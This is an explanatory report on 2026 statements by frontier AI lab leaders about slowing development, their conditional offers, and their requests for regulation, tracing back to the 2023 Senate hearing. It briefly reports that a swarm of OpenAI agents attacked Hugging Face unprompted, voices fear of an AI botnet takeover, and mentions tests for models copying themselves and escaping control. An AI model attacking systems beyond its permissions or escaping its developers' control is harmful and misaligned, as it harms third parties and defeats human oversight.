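# AI company leaders who say they would slow down if rivals did, and who ask to be regulated

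## Who has said they would slow down, and what is in dispute?

Several heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have said that they would slow down if their competitors did, or that governments should make all of them slow down. In January 2026, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if every other big AI company were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he answered, but he added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed to it. Robert Wright, who quoted the exchange that week in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, noted that AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis online. Wright also thought it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the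 other companies to agree.

If leaders like Hassabis mean what they say, and only competition stops them from slowing down, appeals to their conscience will achieve little, but an agreement or a law might achieve a lot. If they do not mean it, a law written to their wishes may mostly benefit them.

### The companies and their leaders

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, which makes Gemini; Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which makes Grok; and Meta. A handful of people speak for these labs, and their posts matter because a chief executive can order a delay that a chairman may only be able to recommend. Only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has changed posts. He gave up the chief executive's title to become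 chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, as Nolan (2026) reported on 5 August in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Even as chief executive he ran a subsidiary, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic run their own companies.

The table lists the main statements of 2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) covers the July statements, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) covers those from September, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) covers those from November.

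| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Post at the time | What he backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | A pause, if all the others joined |
| July | Hassabis, Altman and Amodei | Chief executives of their labs | Regulation of frontier AI, in three separate plans |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Slower growth in capabilities, in three steps |
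| 12 September | Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier" |
| 12 September | Elon Musk | Head of SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" |
| 12 September | Demis Hassabis | Chairman, Google DeepMind; chief scientist, Alphabet | The "direction" of Amodei's essay, details to be worked out |
| 30 November | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | A law, with government power to block training or release |
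| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | Chief executive and president, OpenAI | Limits on how capable AI may become relative to people |
| 30 November | Demis Hassabis | As in September | The British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI |

### What slowing down could mean

These men do not all want the same thing. Chang asked Hassabis about a pause, meaning a temporary halt to training more capable models. Amodei rejects that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, instead proposed "pacing", which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (get them to pursue what their makers intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He wrote that progress "will still seem fast". When others proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little sense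 in it and asked what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be well worth having, since current models act on their own and go wrong in ways that researchers can study. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

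A delayed release is milder still. The lab keeps a finished model from customers for a while but continues its other work. This used to be a fair proxy for going slower, but it is a worse one now because labs use their newest models to help build the next ones. If AI systems come to do all of that work, the field calls it recursive self-improvement. Even an unreleased model can speed up its successor, which is why Amodei asked Congress in November for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next. Anthropic has set itself an experimental wait of 14 days, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

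In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made a different kind of proposal, a cap on how capable "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They would raise the cap as safeguards improve. A lab could develop AI at full speed until it reached the cap. So when several leaders "agree to slow down", they may agree on less than it seems, and a lab could honour one version of the agreement while breaking another.

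### Why labs compete

Labs compete first for customers. OpenAI's revenue tripled in 2025 to $20 billion, according to figures Wright collected, and Amodei said Anthropic's, about half as large, had grown tenfold. In a market growing that fast, a few months is a long time to be behind the leader. Labs also compete for capital. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public in what The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* called the biggest initial offering in history.

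Staff may be the scarcest of the three. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), several of Google's top researchers, including the co-lead of Gemini, left for competing labs in 2026 while Gemini 3.5 Pro was running months late.

American officials want to stay ahead of China, and Amodei accepts that goal. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead.

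These facts suggest what we can call the structural explanation, that competition between companies and between states sets the pace of AI, rather than the wishes of individual leaders. Suppose one lab stops training for half a year and nobody else does. Its rivals, who were only a few months behind or ahead, release better models. Customers and investors move to them, and researchers who want to work on the best systems leave. At the end of the half-year the frontier is about where it would have been anyway, and the lab that cared most about caution has less influence over it. Leaders who foresee this keep going, however much they would like to stop. Whether they are really in this situation, or in one where everyone would hold back if sure the others would too, is a question for game theory.

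In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it jointly. Amodei also signed, as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reported. The signatories are well placed to feel the pressure, but they are also paid by these companies, and it is more comfortable to blame the race than one's own employer. Their testimony is therefore good evidence that the pressure exists and weaker evidence that nobody could resist it.

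Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts two historical cases. The 1975 Asilomar conference did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of the understanding of their risks, while Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. On this account, scientific rivals can sometimes hold back, but commercial rivals rarely do.

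Amodei grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom on safety, but he claims it also drives a "race to the top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then "almost without fail" take an interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can reward caution. But the evidence here is his own account of Anthropic's hiring, and adopting a rival's safety practice is a much smaller concession than letting that rival get ahead.

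### "I would if they did" and "make us all do it"

Hassabis's answer to Chang was a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down or stop only if named others do the same. Leaders also commonly ask for binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by penalties. Altman asked the US Senate for them in 2023, and Amodei did so in November 2026, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, told Axios the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

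A leader who promises to slow down if rivals do is addressing those rivals, and he judges for himself whether they have done enough. A leader who asks for regulation is addressing legislators. A law would provide the assurance that the promise depends on, that rivals will also stop, but it would take the judgement out of his hands and also bind companies that never offered to slow down, some of them much smaller than his. The promise can therefore carry less risk for him than the request. Amodei would have to obey a strict law if Congress passed one, but nobody could compel Hassabis to act on his conditional answer, "I think so".

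Some proposals fall between the two. The watchdog that Hassabis described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) would start with labs voluntarily sharing their models before release. Amodei's September plan combines all the types. Anthropic took the first step alone by promising to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The second step requires cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and some kinds of cooperation need government support to be lawful. The third requires cooperation from other governments.

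### Four ways to read the statements

Observers have understood these statements in roughly four ways:

- The leader wants to go slower, and competition prevents him.
- The leader wants to go slower, and could do more alone than he admits.
- The leader says what profits his company.
- The leader names conditions that he expects nobody ever to meet.

The structural explanation supports the view that AI company leaders are willing to slow down but can't, and the labs use this explanation themselves. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reported that Altman and Brockman argue for shared standards because more cautious companies would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage.

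Some suspect that AI leaders could do more on their own. In theory the labs "could slow the progress of their models at any time", according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press article in The Times of Israel. Altman gave this view some support in September, when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from competition law, before addressing AI safety.

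Those who suspect a profit motive can point to several ways restraint might benefit these companies. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they govern. He thinks large labs can absorb the fixed costs and small developers cannot. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Musk has a business interest too, since Anthropic buys data-centre capacity from him, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out when he endorsed Amodei. A company that has fallen behind might also welcome a freeze. That motive fits Hassabis better in September, when Google was struggling, than in January, when Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's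 Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, thought Google was pulling ahead. Hassabis was already saying in January that slower progress "may be a good thing".

Wright's complaint about the Davos answer fits the last reading, in which a leader need gain only some goodwill from a promise he will never have to keep. The leader could still be sincere, since a person can honestly wish for something he knows will not happen. At another Davos event that week, Amodei said, in Wright's paraphrase, that a slower race would be better for the world but was unrealistic given the geopolitical situation. This reading became harder to apply to rivals within the United States once four of them had endorsed slowing down on the same day. It is still easy to apply to China, where, as Berkowitz wrote, nobody was having a similar moment.

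### Sincerity and being bound

Whether a leader wants to slow down and whether he could do so alone without losing his place to a competitor are separate questions, though much of the public argument places these readings on a single scale from honest to cynical. All four combinations of answers are possible. A leader might enjoy the race and also be unable to slow down alone, so a change of heart would alter nothing. Wright judged Amodei sincere and doubted Altman, partly because Altman had called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024 and OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Even if both judgments are correct, they don't show how able either company is to slow down.

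In September, Sacks treated the two questions as one when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But declining would not show that, because a sincere leader who believed that rivals would overtake him would decline too.

Accepting the dare to slow down would be more informative, but awkward for the labs. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. This is some evidence that he means what he says, because the delay sets Anthropic back in the race. It is also evidence that competition does not completely prevent Anthropic from slowing down. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". A lab that can delay by six weeks may still be unable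 to delay by a year.

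## What exactly have leaders offered, and on what conditions?

Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks without asking anything of its rivals. Most other offers from AI leaders come with conditions, which vary widely. The oldest offer did not require rivals to slow down at all. To understand an offer, we need to know who else must slow down, what would be slowed, what would trigger the slowdown, who would check compliance, and who would make the decisions, but hardly any leader has specified all five.

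### OpenAI's charter, 2018

OpenAI was a young non-profit research organisation when it published its charter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and worried that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

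This commitment is odd because it does not require the rival to slow down or promise anything. OpenAI offered to stop competing with a rival that was ahead, so that the rival would have one fewer competitor and could take more care. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival had good values, cared enough about safety and was really close to building AGI.

Arguably, OpenAI's clause was close to being triggered. In January 2026 Amodei guessed that AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-conscious lab, and by September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as the company winning the race. OpenAI could reject this argument by saying that Amodei's timeline was too short or that Anthropic was not ahead.

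By then, though, OpenAI had published new principles, in April 2026, that did not mention stepping aside (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). The company described itself as "a much larger force in the world" than it had been and promised to be open about changes to its principles. It also expected to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the clause, but the promise means little now that OpenAI has left it out of its restated principles.

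### Agreed limits on growth, 2023

A few months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI made a different kind of offer, in which several labs would slow down together. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to train new models. It also thought that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". It wanted independent audits before releases, public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and governments to know about the largest runs. It thought stopping for good was neither possible nor desirable.

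"May be important" and "will likely be important" are predictions. OpenAI did not commit to slowing down even if the others agreed, and it did not say what would count as a critical juncture.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever, followed on 22 May and was more definite. The three wrote that governments could fold the leading efforts into a single project, or the labs could agree to limit how much capability at the frontier grew each year, with a new international authority backing the agreement. They modelled the authority on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. It would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any effort above a threshold of capability or compute. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting parts of the regime, which individual countries could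 then put into law. Smaller companies and open-source projects well below the threshold would carry on as before.

The earlier offers specified who would take part, what would be slowed and who would inspect. Most later offers lack at least one of these details. The earlier offers left out the size of the yearly limit and its start date.

They also explained why they preferred a speed limit to a stop. Stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", they wrote, because the benefits are so large, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and more groups are trying to build it. They thought a stop would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. But falling costs and more developers would also make a yearly limit hard to enforce. The better argument for a limit is that it demands less, so each participant has less reason to cheat, and that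 for a while only a few labs will be near enough to the frontier for it to affect them.

OpenAI returned to the subject in November 2025, but this time it presented slowing down as a question for the world to consider and did not outline how the labs would do it. According to Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, it wanted frontier labs to agree on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". It also wanted safety research to inform the decision whether to slow development while researchers study systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

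### Davos, January 2026

Hassabis said "I think so" at Davos in reply to a hypothetical from Emily Chang in which every other big AI company was willing to pause. In the rest of his answer, which New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduced, he went beyond a pause and described his long-held hope for an international "CERN equivalent for AI". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states run together. In the AI equivalent, the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together, with philosophers, social scientists and economists involved.

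He then added his own condition, which was much wider than Chang's. He said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed "at least on some kind of minimum standards". That phrase softens the condition a little, since the world could agree on minimum standards without agreeing on a pause. If governments would not cooperate, his fallback was cooperation between the heads of the labs, most of whom he said he got on with, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an unsigned summary of the interview.

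Amodei and Hassabis also appeared together that week in a discussion chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. The World Economic Forum published a machine-made transcript. Hassabis thought it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" so that society could get AGI right, "but that would require some coordination". He gave a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei expected something similar much sooner but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When he asked why they couldn't slow down to it, Minton Beddoes replied, "you could just slow down".

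Amodei answered that the companies could not slow down, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. But he said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the companies would no longer be competing with China. That would leave "competition between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out".

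Amodei has come closer than any other leader to making a direct offer to one named rival, Hassabis. But his condition was a change in American trade policy, and Minton Beddoes had just pointed out that the administration seemed to be doing the opposite. Hassabis therefore had no way to test the offer. Amodei also talked as though only their two companies were in the American race, when OpenAI, xAI and Meta were too.

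Amodei was musing about a delay of at least three years, the gap between his own timeline of one to two years and Hassabis's, which he took to be five to ten. At about the same time he wrote that even "substantially slowing" the technology was "fundamentally untenable", because if companies in democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by government order, authoritarian countries would carry on. The two positions are compatible if a workable slowdown depends entirely on chips, and by September he had settled on a position between them.

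### The employees' letter, July 2026

All of these offers depend on a leader being able to tell whether his rivals have slowed down, and no one had built the means to do that. The 1,386 lab employees who signed the letter in July were addressing this gap when they wrote that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, stressed this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and thought it explained how so many people could sign. Someone who believed a slowdown was years away, or would never be necessary, could still want the option. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, signed while saying he did not know whether or when slowing development might be necessary.

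OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said it believed that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and linked the letter to its own research on recursive self-improvement.

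Support was uneven across the labs. On 28 July Andrew Trask counted 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 per cent of its workforce), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 from Google including DeepMind (1.9 per cent), using LinkedIn's workforce figures. These percentages understate support among the people who build the models, since the workforces include other staff, and Mowshowitz noted that senior staff had signed in much greater proportion. Meta's chief scientist was among them. Mowshowitz was struck by the absence of Musk's company. An offer to slow down "if all the others do" depends on the least interested lab, which here might be Musk's.

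### Amodei's three steps

By early September OpenAI was talking more readily about slowing down. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane wanted the labs to start on voluntary standards at once, "with or without government support". He wrote that if the labs could not meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, the bars should take priority.

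Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

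His plan has three steps, and only the first needs nobody else's cooperation:

- **Embedded evaluators.** They would check a lab's training processes as well as its finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of the other labs.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
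- **Global coordination.** The US and other democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", with due regard to how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei did not make any step wait for the one before it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also urged companies to work out voluntary standards while legislation was under way, because laws take time. Even so, only the two steps that depend on others involve slowing down. Anthropic's unconditional promise was to let outsiders see what it was doing, and a lab can have embedded evaluators while training at full speed. Starting there makes sense, because rivals would hardly accept a limit on growth that nobody could check. Amodei was open about his terms for the other two steps, writing that coordinated pacing would gain time "without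 sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

It is not clear that the democratic countries alone could gain the extra year or two Amodei wanted. He held that they could slow down only by as much as they led China. In the January interview Hassabis had put Chinese companies "maybe only six months behind", according to Stellar Moments. If that was still about right in September, coordination among democracies would yield perhaps half a year, and the rest would have to come from a longer lead or from China's agreement. That explains why Amodei's plan included so much unrelated to safety testing: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Alberto, however, wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China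 was already too far behind for Amodei's worries to threaten Western dominance.

### The replies of 12 September

Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, which had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators. Hassabis backed the direction of the essay and left the details for later. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* paraphrased him as adding that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public.

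Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole of Amodei's plan. Altman matched the one step that Anthropic had taken without waiting for anyone else. He explicitly agreed about pacing, but he did not name a limit that OpenAI would accept or the rivals that would also have to accept it.

Musk's addition is harder to reconcile with his endorsement. Amodei's first reason for going slower was that AI is speeding up AI development, and a model that a lab withholds from customers can still do that. Withholding it would keep it from criminals, but the public would know less about how far the speedup had gone. Musk may only have been predicting what the labs would do. If he was making a proposal, it was to slow down releases, so he and Amodei might both agree to slow down but mean different things.

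### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that Altman said it would be "very bad" if the companies developing AI treated the next four years like the last four. He wanted shared safety standards because the labs knew too little about one another's practices. On 30 November, he and Brockman then set out what those standards might be.

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One was a cap on superintelligence relative to people. The other would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman justified the cap by arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Most other proposals assume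 that the danger lies in AI that pursues the wrong goals. The cap could rise as people became more capable, as well as when safeguards improved.

The statement contains a promise and a proposal, and only the proposal depends on rivals. Altman and Brockman promised that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They thought every frontier lab should be willing to say the same, but did not make their promise conditional on others doing so. They also proposed shared thresholds, which are meant to be reciprocal. They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

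To measure capability they suggested perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Take a passage of *N* words and write *p*ᵢ for the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came in position *i*. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

If a model gave a probability of one quarter to each word that actually appeared, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

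The measure has weaknesses, some of which OpenAI admits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A perplexity score alone also does not show how far a model is above or below people, which is what the limit is supposed to be about. Still, the labs had no common measure before, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's as a step towards one.

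Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it, as Diario TI noted. This is a step back in some respects from what they wrote in May 2023, when they had in mind an international inspectorate and a limit on the yearly rate of progress. That limit would have started to bind as soon as the labs agreed on it, whereas the ceiling they now propose would bind only when models reach it. They suggested that the criteria for the first ceiling should focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, which might make it bind fairly soon, since models have become harder to monitor as they improve.

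They wrote that developers alone should not decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). In 2023, OpenAI also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI, and admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman now calls the matter "a very deep question" for society, but he has still not proposed a way for society to answer it.

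### The conditions side by side

| Offer | Who must reciprocate | What would slow | What triggers it | Who verifies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Nobody | OpenAI's own competing work | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Not stated | OpenAI, case by case |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | The most advanced developers | Growth of compute | "Critical junctures" | Independent auditors, for releases | Not stated |
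| *Governance of superintelligence*, 2023 | The leading developers | Yearly growth in capability | Not stated | An international inspectorate | The labs jointly, or governments |
| Hassabis to Chang, January 2026 | All big AI companies, and then the whole world | Development of bigger models | Agreement by all the others | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei at Davos, January 2026 | Google DeepMind | The approach to human-level AI | An end to US chip sales to China | Not stated | Washington first, then the two lab heads |
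| Amodei's democratic coordination, September 2026 | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Growth in capability | Agreement on common standards | Embedded evaluators | The companies, with government support |
| Amodei's global coordination, September 2026 | Authoritarian governments, chiefly China's | Not specified | Agreement between governments | Not settled | Governments |
| Musk's remark, September 2026 | Not stated | Releases only | Not stated | Not stated | Each company |
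| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | The other frontier labs | Capability relative to people | A capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Not stated | The labs by agreement, and society on the ceiling |

The verification column has the most gaps. Only Amodei's September plan and OpenAI's May 2023 post provide for someone to check whether labs are slowing down, and of these checkers only the embedded evaluators have begun work. Without a checker, each leader has to judge whether the others have slowed down, and one who doesn't want to slow down can always conclude that they haven't.

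In most rows the companies would also make the decisions, which is what Karpf objects to. He granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse. But he asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and whether the head of the leading company should set the pace. Amodei had moved towards this view by November, when he proposed five principles for legislation. In Diario TI's summary, OpenAI's November proposal relies on agreement between labs, while Amodei's relies on the law.

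The offers also differ in who else must agree. Some require a handful of rival labs, some require all the frontier companies in democratic countries, and Hassabis's requires everybody. Each added party can only lower the chance that the condition is met, and that chance can never exceed the chance that the most reluctant party agrees. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader is waiting for four rivals, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all four agree is about 24 per cent. Adding a government with a 10 per cent chance of agreeing cuts it to 2.4 per cent. In reality, one lab's agreement makes the next more likely, which raises the chance that all the labs agree, but it has little effect on a government that has its own reasons to refuse.

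A leader who requires more rivals to join before he slows down is committing to less. He may still be acting in good faith, because the condition may reflect what he believes about his competitors. If Hassabis thinks that Chinese labs are six months behind, a pause by Western labs alone would be of little use to him after six months. An agreement among fewer parties is easier to reach but also easier for outsiders to undermine. Amodei's plan is meant to avoid this tradeoff by combining a narrow agreement among democracies now with export controls to keep outsiders from catching up while it lasts.

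OpenAI's offers have come to depend on more companies. The charter clause involved only one rival, and OpenAI could have acted on it alone. Every proposal the company has made since 2023 for slowing down together requires several labs to agree first.

### A pause that included everyone

Amodei has never offered to pause on any condition of this kind. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build it safely. He adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever stopped believing the last of these, "we would stop". That promise is in one way the strongest in his essays, because it does not depend on rivals, but it would take effect only if his company's own beliefs changed. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks powerful AI can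 be built safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't.

Mowshowitz also noted that the argument about authoritarian states works only against a pause that leaves them out. If China stopped too, the other two reasons would have to justify continuing by themselves. He therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, a request he credits to the blogger Scott Alexander. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would think even that pause bad, and in that case wants him to say so and admit that his other objections are enough.

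If Amodei would refuse a pause that bound everyone, then the structural explanation, that competition keeps leaders from pausing, does not apply to him, though competition may limit how far he can slow down. The benefits of AI do not settle the question for him, since a temporary pause would only postpone them and an indefinite one would risk losing them. Hassabis, asked nearly the same question about a temporary pause, said he thought he would support it.

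## What binding rules have they asked for since the 2023 Senate hearing?

Since 2023, lab leaders have also asked for laws that would bind both them and their rivals, but the rules they want have changed. For part of that time, Altman argued against a rule he had once proposed.

### A licence that the government could withdraw

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing in *Transcript*. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Marcus had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of the field.

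Altman began cautiously, saying in his opening statement that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he mentioned "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is much weaker than licensing, because officials can refuse a licence, while a developer might register a model just by filing a form.

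Under questioning he went further. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then suggested an agency that could also take a licence away, which might put a careless company out of business, and Altman said that "clearly" it should have that power. When Senator John Kennedy later asked what each witness would do as king or queen for a day, Altman included Graham's suggestion in his own plan:

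- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could withdraw the licence, and it would enforce safety standards.
- The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One test would be whether the model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
- Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

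So Altman wanted the government to approve the most capable models before the public could use them.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold would be. Altman said the easiest method was to measure the computing power that went into a model, and to adjust the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs or to help create new biological agents, which he said would be harder to define but more accurate. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need licences. The scheme was for systems approaching AGI, which he said might take a long time to arrive.

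Altman wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, with lighter rules for startups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress, and it might impose burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. But rules based on a model's capabilities would spare small firms only for a while. Once it is cheap to train a model that can help design a pathogen, small firms will train such models too, and the reason for licensing them will be as strong as it is for OpenAI.

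Altman opposed the six-month halt to training models beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, that Musk and many others had recently called for in an open letter. When Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses whether they agreed with the letter, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that he preferred standards a model must pass before training to a halt of fixed length. He expected that labs would sometimes need to stop because they had found something they did not understand. His answer counts a little against the suspicion that he supported only restrictions that suited OpenAI, since the halt would have done the company little harm and would have kept rivals from overtaking it.

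### What Marcus and IBM wanted

Marcus also wanted an agency, preferably at cabinet level, but his would resemble the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines. A developer would make a safety case that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would judge it. The agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. He also wanted public money for research on making AI trustworthy, and perhaps an international agency.

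Altman's licence would apply to a powerful model even if nobody outside the company had used it. Marcus's review would apply when a company wanted to release a product to something like 100 million people, even if the model was fairly weak. He was content for research to continue and for companies to release products to a million or ten million users first, because that might reveal problems sooner. The burden of proof also differs. Altman's regulators would have to think of a danger in advance to test for it, whereas Marcus's developer would have to persuade sceptical scientists that the product was safe enough.

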